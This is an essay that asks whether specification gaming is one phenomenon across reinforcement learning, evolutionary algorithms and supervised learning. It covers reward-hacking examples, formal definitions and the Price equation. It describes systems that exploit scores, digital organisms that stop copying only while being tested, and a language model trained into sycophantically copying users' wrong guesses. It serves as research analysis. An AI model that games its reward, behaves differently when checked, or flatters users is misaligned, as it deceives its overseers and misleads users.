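# Is specification gaming one phenomenon across reinforcement learning, evolution and supervised learning?

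## Three kinds of failure and what it would mean for them to be one

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies a stated objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Their post for the AI company DeepMind, *Specification gaming*, drew on a collection of about 60 examples. In one, a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

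That arm learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and collects rewards. Similar failures occur in evolutionary algorithms, which breed designs over generations, and in supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples. Researchers in the three fields have mostly described these failures separately. A remedy or forecast from one field should work in the others if the failures share a cause, but may not if they only look alike.

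### How each method uses a score

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for what happens. Its policy is the rule that sets how likely it is to take each action in each situation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The robot tries things out, and the algorithm changes the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The goal is to maximize the return, which is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

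An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, such as controllers for a walking robot. It copies them, alters the copies at random, and uses a fitness function to choose which ones leave offspring. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) calls these three processes replication, variation and selection. In the paper's example, a controller's fitness is the distance the robot walks before it falls. The algorithm only has to pick the controllers whose robots walked farthest, without working out which joint or step earned the score.

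Supervised learning starts from a fixed set of examples labeled with the right answers, such as photographs labeled "cow" or "sheep". A loss function measures how far the model's answer on each example is from the label, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. With the sign reversed, the loss is a score that training raises, just as reinforcement learning raises return and evolution raises fitness. Researchers then usually test the model on examples from the same source that they held back from training.

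A reinforcement learning agent and an evolving population generate their own behaviour, and they can end up in situations that nobody had in mind when writing the score. A classifier in ordinary supervised training, by contrast, has only the dataset. It cannot search for new inputs on which its loss would be low, so any loophole it uses must already be in the examples. Its training accuracy also cannot rise once it gets every training label right, whereas a simulated robot can often go a little faster.

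### What each field calls the failure

In reinforcement learning, specification gaming is usually called reward hacking. Besides the Lego arm, Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat in the racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, but it went in circles hitting the same blocks. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the specification rather than to the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. They count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward, so an agent that exploits a bug in its simulator is also gaming the specification.

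Lehman and colleagues classify the evolutionary version under "misspecified fitness functions"; a shorter name is fitness exploitation. One evolved lens system beat the best previously known designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In another project, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, but the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their energy model to forbid this. The next run produced a solution that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

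Krakovna and colleagues' definition already covers these cases. In a sequel to the evolutionary collection, Dharna and colleagues conclude from 26 further accounts that such surprises are a general feature of complex learning systems. Their evidence supports the claim that the pattern is widespread, but it cannot show how common the pattern is or what produces it, because both collections consist of stories chosen for being surprising. For the evolutionary collection, Lehman and colleagues received 90 submissions and printed 32 anecdotes.

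Shortcut learning comes from work on classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. Only some of the possible rules fit the training examples, and only some of those also fit new examples from the same source. The rules that pass both tests include the intended rule, which keeps working when the data change in some systematic way, and shortcuts, which do not.

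Their demonstration uses a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures of this sort easily but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would each have been enough to sort the training pictures, and nothing in the pictures showed which one the researchers intended.

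Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shortcut learning may be common to all learning systems, including biological ones. They describe a maze experiment in which rats seemed to distinguish colours that their eyes can barely register. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for odour. In their human example, a student named Alice reads history to understand it, but Bob, who learns the chapter by rote, does better on a multiple-choice exam.

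This is weak support for so broad a claim. The rat story rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s, which its source confirmed by email in 2019. Alice and Bob are an illustration, although the paper also cites education research in which rote learning works on multiple-choice tests and typically fails on essays. The cases show that the description fits rats and students, but not that a rat, a student and a network go wrong for the same reason.

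Geirhos and colleagues extend the term to the other two methods. They count it as a shortcut when a program playing Tetris paused the game so that it would never lose. One experiment in Lehman and colleagues' collection makes this extension look natural. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn, within a lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The successful networks ignored what the objects looked like. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only needed to reverse its last result. An evolutionary algorithm had produced what a specialist in classifiers would call a shortcut, and the researchers fixed it in a way such a specialist would recognize, by shuffling the order of the objects.

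### A definition that works for any score

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J(π) be the return that a policy π can expect under the true reward, and let P(π) be its expected return under the proxy, the measurable reward that stands in for the true one. The proxy is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

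P(π′) > P(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. Suppose the robot earns 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable, because no switch from one set of rooms to another earns the robot more while leaving fewer rooms clean. If the robot instead earns 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the proxy is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1.

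Both inequalities in the definition are strict, so ties do not count as hacking. Under the unhackable proxy, the robot earns 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and also 2 for cleaning the whole house. It can therefore leave the kitchen dirty forever and still get a perfect score. The owner does not get the intended outcome, yet by the definition no hacking has occurred.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that unhackable proxies are rare. A reward is trivial if every policy earns the same return under it, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. The theorem states that if a set of policies contains an open set (roughly, a policy that can be adjusted slightly in every direction without leaving the set), then two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The set of all policies that may choose actions at random meets this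 condition. So does the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best score, so the result still holds when only good policies are considered.

The proof uses the linearity of expected return, which is the sum of the rewards for each combination of situation and action, weighted by how often the policy gets there. Unless two such sums always rise together, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other, and an open set of policies allows that change. This is why the cleaning robot's proxy, unhackable before, becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. Cleaning the kitchen for certain is worth 1 to the owner and earns 0 proxy reward, while cleaning the attic on the toss of a coin is worth 0.5 on average and earns 0.5.

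A non-trivial, non-equivalent and unhackable proxy does always exist for a finite set of policies, subject to a small technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added to the original statement.

The definition still applies in full when fitness or negative loss replaces return, because it needs only two rankings of the same candidates. In evolution, the proxy can be the fitness function and the true objective a usable lens. In supervised learning, the proxy can be the negative loss on the training photographs, and the true objective can be accuracy on next year's photographs.

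The theorem needs more care, because neither the fitness of a genome nor the loss of a network is, in general, linear in the numbers that the algorithm adjusts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* deals with the same obstacle in a related problem, where the agent has the right reward but a wrong model of its environment. The proof uses gradients, the directions in which each score rises fastest. If at some point the two gradients are nonzero and point in different directions, some small step raises one score and lowers the other. This requires only that the scores are smooth and that small steps are possible in every direction, so it also applies to a network's parameters, with one loss for the training data and another for the data that matter. The rest of the proof shows that if the gradients always point the same way, the two scores give identical rankings everywhere. That part relies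 on a special algebraic form of expected return, which a network's loss need not have. The theorem does not apply to a finite list of genomes, where a fitness function that merges two neighbouring grades of true quality and otherwise keeps their order is unhackable.

A result this general explains little about any particular failure. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition counts pairs of policies that training would never produce; for example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a way to solve climate change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a proxy is hackable does not settle whether the trained policy will perform well or badly. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback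 to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Their definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

### Four meanings of "one phenomenon"

In the weakest sense, these failures are one phenomenon because the same description fits them all. In each case a system did well by the measure in use and failed at what its designers wanted. But this description is loose enough to fit Bob's exam too, and it can hide distinctions that matter. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning as names for much the same behaviour. Yet the situation it discusses involves two learners. A reward model, fitted to human judgments, picks up a link between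 long answers and approval. A language model then trains on that reward and writes long answers. The reward model has learned a shortcut from data, while the language model is maximizing the score it receives. Goal misgeneralization is even harder to group with the other two, because *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for agents that pursue the wrong goal although the specification was correct.

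A stronger claim is that the same mathematics governs all three. Skalse and colleagues' definition and the argument from gradients both make this claim substantive. But shared mathematics doesn't establish a shared cause. Heat in a metal bar and ink in still water spread according to the same equation, even though different physical processes cause the spreading.

The claim that matters in practice is that the failures have the same cause. If they do, changing some single factor, and nothing else, would remove the failure in all three methods. Anecdotes seldom test this, but comparisons that hold the score fixed and change the optimizer, or hold both fixed and change the data, come much closer to testing it.

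Finally, the failures might have the same remedy. They could share one without sharing a cause, since a person who inspects every result before anyone uses it would catch failures with many causes. The remedies so far are mostly specific to one case, such as shuffling the food or patching the energy model.

### Three explanations and a question that separates them

Three possible causes recur in this literature. One is optimization pressure, which is how strongly a procedure favours high-scoring candidates. Krakovna and colleagues argue that even a slight error in the specification may let a very good algorithm find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. The same idea underlies Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

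Another is inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others for reasons other than their score. The stars and moons offer a clean illustration. The network that learned position was fully connected, meaning that each of its units received input from the whole image. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut by design. The data and the labels could stay exactly as they were. (They use "inductive bias" more widely, to include the training data and the loss function; the narrower sense keeps the learner apart from what it learns from.)

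The last is the data artifact, a regularity that comes from how people collected the data and not from the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains the idea with a classifier that must separate waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds do appear more often against water, so that correlation exists in the world, and the background misleads only because the designer wants the classifier to judge the bird. If all the waterbird pictures happened to carry one photographer's signature, the correlation would come from the sampling alone, so only the signature is an artifact in the strict sense. The alternating food and poison were also an artifact, although that experiment had no dataset of the usual kind.

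These explanations can work together, and unified accounts often combine them implicitly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose that reward hacking arises when training strongly optimises a capable model for a score that compresses complicated human aims into something simple. Compression can give different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may earn equal reward. Pressure toward a higher score cannot favour either proof when their scores are equal. The paper argues that training leads to the fabricated one because reaching a high score that way takes less computation. That may well be right, but it is a claim about inductive bias, because it concerns what the learner finds easy.

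This suggests checking in every case whether the unintended solution scored higher than, the same as or lower than the intended one on the training objective.

The answer matters because more optimization pressure can raise, lower or leave unchanged the chance of getting an unintended solution. Suppose a procedure draws candidates at random, 1 in 100 of them unintended, and keeps the one with the highest score. Drawing more candidates means more optimization pressure. If the unintended solution scores higher than the intended one, the chance of keeping it rises from 1% with one draw to 63% with 100 draws and over 99% with 500. If the two score the same and the procedure breaks ties at random, the chance stays at 1% however many candidates it draws. If the unintended solution scores lower, the chance falls to 0.01% with just two draws.

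Pressure alone can therefore explain only unintended solutions that score higher than the intended one. When the two tie, something else must favor the unintended solution, such as a learner's bias toward whatever is easy to reach. When the unintended solution scores lower, the search must have stopped early or got stuck, and more pressure ought to help. Some of the well-known examples may be of this last kind, since Skalse and colleagues point out that not all of them are optimal by the proxy.

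The answers do not correspond neatly to the three methods. The boat in Coast Runners scored higher than the intended solution because the extra rewards had made circling the best policy available. The Lego arm is less clear. The bottom face of the red block is one block above the table when the block stands on a blue one, and roughly as high when the red block lies upside down on the table. If the blocks were of equal height, the two solutions scored about the same, and the arm learned the one that required less skill. This standard example of reward hacking may therefore be closer to the stars and moons than to the boat.

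Supervised learning does not always produce ties either. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to learn a shortcut when the intended feature is noisier than the spurious one, and the shortcut is then the better predictor on the training data. The comparison also has to use the objective that training optimized. Two classifiers can both get every training label right and still differ in loss, because common loss functions also reward confidence.

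The comparison is hard because a failed run gives only the score of the solution the learner found. To get the score of the intended solution, someone has to build that solution by hand, train a model on data without the loophole, or, as with the Lego blocks, work out the score from the reward function.

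## The same movement exploits found by evolution and by reinforcement learning

Researchers have used both evolution and reinforcement learning to make simulated robots move as far or as fast as possible, which makes these robots useful for comparing the two methods. Both have produced some very similar failures.

### Bodies that fell instead of walking

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) evolved bodies made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. Lehman and colleagues recount that a land creature's fitness was its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel farther.

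A rough calculation shows why taller towers scored higher. If a uniform tower tips over without its base slipping, its centre of mass moves sideways by half the tower's height. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of one-twentieth of the height per second, so a tower twice as tall scores twice as much, and it needs no controller. Falling therefore outscored anything that could barely crawl. It is less clear that falling outscored good walking, since a competent walker covers much more than half its own height in ten seconds. Lehman and colleagues argue that falling was simpler to evolve than active locomotion, which is a claim about how easy a solution is to reach rather than how well it scores.

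Sims still scored creatures on velocity, but let each one settle under gravity before measuring its motion. Tall creatures that toppled over did so before measurement began, so the fall did not add to their scores.

Krcah later bred creatures for jumping and had more trouble. The score was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall, static towers. Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Evolution then produced creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot into the air. This improved the jump score nearly tenfold, putting the unintended solution clearly above the intended one.

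In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, Ha (2018) let a reinforcement learning algorithm adjust the body of a simulated two-legged walker along with its behaviour. The walker earned reward for crossing uneven ground without falling over. Ha allowed each leg part to shrink or grow by at most 75%, and within that limit the results were sensible. The walker hopped along on thin, springy legs and averaged 359 points, against 347 for the original body. Ha warns that without the limit the method can produce unrealistic designs, some of which appear in a collection of "bloopers". Dharna and colleagues call these exploits closely related to Sims's falling towers. Ha's paper gives no scores for the bloopers, so again we can't compare them with ordinary walking.

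Ha's algorithm also closely resembles evolution. It drew 192 candidates from a probability distribution, each a complete set of numbers for body and behaviour, and tried each one 16 times on the task. It then shifted the distribution toward the candidates that had received more reward. Ha points out that some well-known evolution strategies are closely based on the same method. The falling towers show that a policy-gradient method can find the same kind of exploit as a genetic algorithm, but the two procedures have much in common.

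### Robots that moved without their feet

Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after a leg broke, so they first built a large repertoire of gaits in simulation. They used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution it finds for each combination of chosen features. The features were the fractions of time that each of the six feet touched the ground, and the score was speed. The researchers assumed that the algorithm would find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, it found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

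The elbow walk never had to outscore ordinary walking, because MAP-Elites compares a gait only with others in the same cell, and no ordinary gait can occupy a cell for gaits without foot contact. Lehman and colleagues class the elbow walk as an unexpected but valid solution and mention no fix. That classification seems right, because the project's goal was to find as many different gaits as possible, and a robot with damaged feet might need this one.

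Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, built the same kind of map for a simulated humanoid, with speed as the score and the contact times of the two feet as the features. Their method uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train one copy of the current policy to move faster and one copy per foot to keep that foot on the ground. The changes in the copies' parameters give directions in which to change the policy. The method mixes these directions in random proportions, tests the resulting policies, and shifts the proportions toward the mixtures that improved the map most. When it ranks the results, it favours policies that fill empty cells.

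Humanoid tasks normally end a trial when the torso drops below a set height. Batra's team told Dharna and colleagues that they had removed this cutoff to see what would happen. The humanoid immediately fell over and glided forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground. Restoring the usual cutoff would end such a trial at once.

The policies of the humanoid and the six-legged robot improved in different ways, but the two specifications were nearly identical. Both maps had a cell for the fastest gait without foot contact, which a robot can fill only by moving on some other part of its body. The optimizers also overlap, because Batra and colleagues' method uses an evolution strategy to adjust the mixing proportions.

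### Energy from errors in the simulator

Sims, quoted in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, predicted that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bugs in a simulation. Sims had seen this happen in a simulator that calculated motion in small steps, using a simple method whose errors could build up when parts moved fast. Some swimming creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and gained enough speed from these errors to shoot through the water.

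Lehman and colleagues describe a later case from Cheney and colleagues, who evolved soft robots made of many cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, which made the steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the floor before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, and the robots moved across the ground by vibrating. To prevent this, the researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

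Reinforcement learning agents have exploited contact physics too. Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps, rewarding one team for hiding and the other for finding the hiders. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the simulation let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were standing on the ground. Seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall. Riding boxes let seekers reach hiders who had locked them out, and removing the ramps kept seekers from using them, so each trick raised the reward of the team that used it.

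In an early version without boundaries, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. Baker and colleagues then enclosed the area and penalized agents for leaving it.

### Targets that come back

The boat in *Coast Runners* is the only case here for which the researchers reported a comparison with human play. Dharna and colleagues quote the AI company OpenAI's account of the experiment. The boat found an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle there, timed so that it hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. More importantly, OpenAI adds that no boat can score as much by completing the course normally.

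Several features of the track had to come together. Suppose that each target is worth p points and that one lap of the lagoon takes T seconds. A boat that circles for H seconds then earns about

3pH/T,

which keeps growing for as long as the boat continues. A boat that races to the finish and passes each target once earns some fixed total S. Circling wins as soon as H is greater than ST/3p. If the targets did not reappear, circling would earn only 3p in all, and racing past the same three targets and others besides would beat it.

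The lagoon mattered because it had room for the boat to turn and three targets on one short loop, which kept T small. Any points or time the boat lost to fires and collisions were too little to cancel the gain. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have circled if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the track had had no lagoon. That is plausible, but they don't mention testing it by moving a target.

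An evolution strategy run by a team at the University of Freiburg found the same kind of loop in the Atari game *Q\*bert*, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. Lehman and colleagues report that the program lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it and collected the points for killing it. Because of a bug, the game did not deduct a life, so the program could repeat the jump until the time limit. It also found a way to complete the first level that left the platforms blinking and kept adding points, which raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

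### A circuit that picked up radio and organisms that stopped for a test

A careful reader of the rules might have foreseen the loophole in *Coast Runners*. The behaviour in two evolutionary experiments would have been harder to foresee, because it depended on things outside the score.

Bird and Layzell (2002) tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, on a board of programmable switches. They left out the capacitors, which normally set the rhythm of such a circuit. As Dharna and colleagues describe it, the fitness function rewarded any measurable signal, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, and a steady rhythm. One circuit reached a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

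The score sampled the output for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and a borrowed signal could look steady for that long. The exploit also depended on the computers, which were not part of the design. A longer sample might have exposed this circuit without ruling out a receiver tuned to a steadier source. Dharna and colleagues do not mention a fix.

Ofria was studying how digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, cope with high mutation rates. To isolate that effect, Ofria tried to block every mutation that made an organism copy itself faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Lehman and colleagues report that copying rates held steady at first and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same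 inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared, so they passed the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. That helped, but copying rates still rose. Organisms sped up their copying by performing certain computational tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it survived, it could still use the tasks to copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He instead tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

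Selection alone explains the result, so there is no need to assume that the organisms were hiding their ability. Deletion removed the mutants that were fast during the test, and competition favoured those that were fast outside it, so the organisms that remained were slow only during the test.

### Natural selection has no specification to game

Ofria's experiment combined two kinds of selection. The organisms competed for limited resources with no target set for them, which Lehman and colleagues class as natural selection. Ofria's deletion rule was artificial selection, like a breeder choosing which animals may reproduce with some goal in mind. The organisms got around the rule, but they could not have got around the competition, because winning it meant only leaving more copies.

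Natural selection has no designer and no stated score, so no gap can open between what a designer wants and what a score measures. Biologists do speak of fitness in nature, but they use the word to describe how well organisms reproduce, which nobody chose as a substitute for something else. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, accordingly traces reward hacking in evolutionary computation to an incomplete or incorrect fitness function.

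Ray's Tierra was an artificial world of self-copying programs with no fitness function. Some programs evolved into parasites that lacked the code for copying themselves and ran their neighbours' code instead, which made them shorter and quicker to copy. Ray had set the programs no task, so this was not cheating, though it resembles it. If he had been trying to breed programs that copy themselves unaided, and had scored them only by their number of offspring, the same parasites would have been a clear example of an exploit.

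The difference between what is selected for and what is wanted also appears outside computers. Biologists who breed proteins in the laboratory often select for an easily measured indicator of the property they want, and often get proteins that satisfy the indicator but lack the property. Lehman and colleagues quote "you get what you select for" as the first rule of that field.

### What the recurrence shows

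Evolution produced both the falling bodies and the footless gaits, and reinforcement learning later produced close variants of each. Because similar exploits recur under different optimization methods, Dharna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is not specific to one optimization algorithm. They extend the point to any system that maximizes an objective, including an image-translation network that hid information in its output.

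This is sound as a claim about what can happen. One good pair of examples is enough to refute the idea that only evolution, or only reinforcement learning, produces specification gaming, even if someone picked the pair because it was surprising. Dharna and colleagues may not have chosen the best pairs for this purpose, because the optimizers they compared have so much in common. Sims's swimmers and the hide-and-seek agents came from less closely related methods, although they exploited different bugs.

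Dharna and colleagues go further when they write that the two methods "routinely discover similar exploits" and that mischief is the rule for AI agents. Stories chosen for being surprising cannot support these claims. If specification gaming occurred in one evolution project out of ten and one reinforcement learning project out of a thousand, two collections of the best stories could still look alike. Similar stories are also easy to find after the fact, since the two collections allow 832 pairings of an older story with a newer one. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often researchers encounter such surprises, which would begin to show how common they are.

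The recurrence of these exploits is less informative about their causes. The successful repairs described here changed the score, the simulator, the starting conditions or the range of permitted bodies, and none replaced the optimizer. This fits the view that the fault lies in the specification, but it is weak evidence, because researchers who find a bug in a simulator naturally fix the bug, and a different optimizer might sometimes also have worked.

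Finding the same exploits with both methods also doesn't show that they scored higher than the intended solutions. Watson and Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light and expected them to steer smoothly, with each light sensor controlling the opposite wheel. Many instead reached the light by spinning. They found that a very large share of the possible genomes produced spinning, while smooth steering needed a delicate balance that few genomes had. Spinning also had advantages, such as working at high speed, so both its score and its abundance may have contributed to its success. If some exploits are abundant in the same way, evolution and reinforcement learning could both find them even if they scored no higher. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to run both optimizers on the same score in the same environment, and also record what the intended solution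 earns there.

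## One equation for selection and reward training, applied to language models

Spinning may have spread among Watson and Ficici's robots because it scored well, or because a large share of possible genomes produced it. In 1970 George Price published an equation that puts these two influences in separate terms, and biologists have since used it to track how a trait's average changes under natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for language models in reinforcement learning and compares it with measurements.

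### The Price equation term by term

Suppose that type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of a population and has the value zᵢ for some trait. The trait could be body length, or simply 1 for robots that spin and 0 for robots that don't. The type's relative fitness wᵢ is the share of the next generation that descends from it, divided by its present share. A type with 10% of the population and 20% of the offspring has a relative fitness of 2, and the average over the whole population is always 1. Offspring may differ from their parents, so let Δzᵢ be the average difference for type i. The change in the population's average trait is then

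Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The equation follows from subtracting the old average from the new one. The new average is the sum of qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) over all types, and the old average is the sum of qᵢzᵢ. Their difference is the sum of qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ plus the sum of qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ. The first of these sums is the covariance of w and z because w averages 1.

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when types with more of the trait leave more descendants. The rest is the transmission term, which measures how offspring differ from their parents. Suppose half the robots spin, half steer smoothly, and both kinds leave equally many offspring, so the selection term is zero. If mutation turns 10% of the smooth robots' offspring into spinners, and only 2% of the spinners' offspring into smooth steerers, the transmission term is 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.04, and spinning rises from 50% to 54% with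 no advantage in score.

### How a rare exploit grows

Relative fitness in this equation only records which types grew. In *The Price equation program*, Frank (2018) notes that the equation does not by itself calculate how frequencies change. Predicting that change requires a further assumption about what makes a type grow.

The simplest assumption is that a type's fitness is proportional to its score fᵢ and that offspring are copies of their parents. Let the trait be 1 for type i and 0 for every other type, so that its average is just the type's share. The Price equation then becomes

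Δqᵢ = qᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)/f̄,

where f̄ is the average score. A type grows if it scores above average, and it grows faster the more common it already is and the larger its lead. Biologists call this rule replicator dynamics. A closely related version multiplies each share by exp(score) at every step and then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

If an honest strategy starts with a 99% share and scores 0.6, and an exploit starts with a 1% share and scores 1.0, each step multiplies the ratio of exploit to honest strategy by exp(0.4), or about 1.49. The exploit reaches 45% after 11 steps, 55% after 12 and 99% after 23. The arithmetic is the same whether a step is a generation of robots or an update to a policy that chooses between two actions. If the exploit had also scored 0.6, it would have stayed at 1%.

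### Ordinary policy gradients hold rare actions back

Whether a policy in training really follows this rule depends on the algorithm. A softmax policy gives each action a number, called a logit, and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of that number. To multiply probabilities by exp(reward), an algorithm has to add each action's reward rᵢ to its logit. Ordinary policy-gradient training instead changes the logits in the direction in which the expected reward J rises fastest. Differentiating J shows that the logit of action i then moves in proportion to

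πᵢ(rᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the action's current probability. Subtracting J makes no difference by itself, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The factor πᵢ does make a difference. A policy seldom tries a rare action, so the action seldom contributes to the update and its logit barely moves.

Under the ordinary gradient, the exploit in the example starts to grow at about one-fiftieth of its speed under replicator dynamics. With a step size of 1, it takes about 137 steps to become the majority, compared with 12 under replicator dynamics. If its starting probability were 0.0001, it would take about 12,500 steps under the ordinary gradient and 24 under replicator dynamics. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* lists "rich-get-richer" dynamics among the ways a model's starting point affects its training.

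The natural gradient removes this handicap because it measures a step by how much the action probabilities change, while the ordinary gradient measures it by how much the logits change. For a softmax policy, this exactly cancels the factor πᵢ, so a natural-gradient step adds a multiple of rᵢ to each logit and reproduces the exponential rule.

Two optimizers can therefore increase the same score but differ greatly in how long a rare exploit stays rare. The exact step counts from this example would not carry over to a language model, because its responses share parameters, so an update on one prompt also changes the answers to others, and because common optimizers rescale each step.

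### Traits that spread without being the target

Soubki and colleagues treat each prompt-response pair as a member of a population. A pair's relative fitness is the probability of the response after a training update divided by its probability before. If the trait is a property of the text, such as how flattering it is, the transmission term is zero, because the update doesn't change how flattering a given response is.

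They say that a trait hitchhikes if training makes it more or less common even though the reward does not explicitly target it. Their example from biology is Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes. Starting in 1959, Belyaev bred the foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

Their experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or a simplified form of it. GRPO draws several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. This division makes the size of a lead matter less. If one response earns more than seven others that all earn the same, it is reinforced equally strongly whether its lead is 0.4 or 0.01. But an exploit can be reinforced only when it is sampled, and one with a probability of 1% appears in only about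 8% of groups of eight.

The simplest experiment used a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden quality determined each action's chance of a reward. Each action also had or lacked a trait that did not affect the reward, and Soubki and colleagues varied the correlation between this trait and quality. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones, although the reward was the same in every setting.

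### A model that learned to copy the user's guess

The next experiment measured sycophancy in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model. The model answered four-option arithmetic questions. Each training prompt included a user's guess at the answer, except in a control group. The guess was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the condition. The reward was 1 for the right option and 0 for anything else. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions.

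For testing, Soubki and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 512 questions, with the user suggesting a different wrong option in each. They counted how often the model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose that option when the user suggested the other wrong one. A model that ignores the user's suggestion scores 0, and one that always copies it scores 1.

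Models trained with guesses that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong guess. In the other conditions, the guess had almost no effect by the end of training. Soubki and colleagues also estimated the selection term at every update and added up the estimates. In every condition, the total differed from the measured change by less than 0.033, averaged over the three runs.

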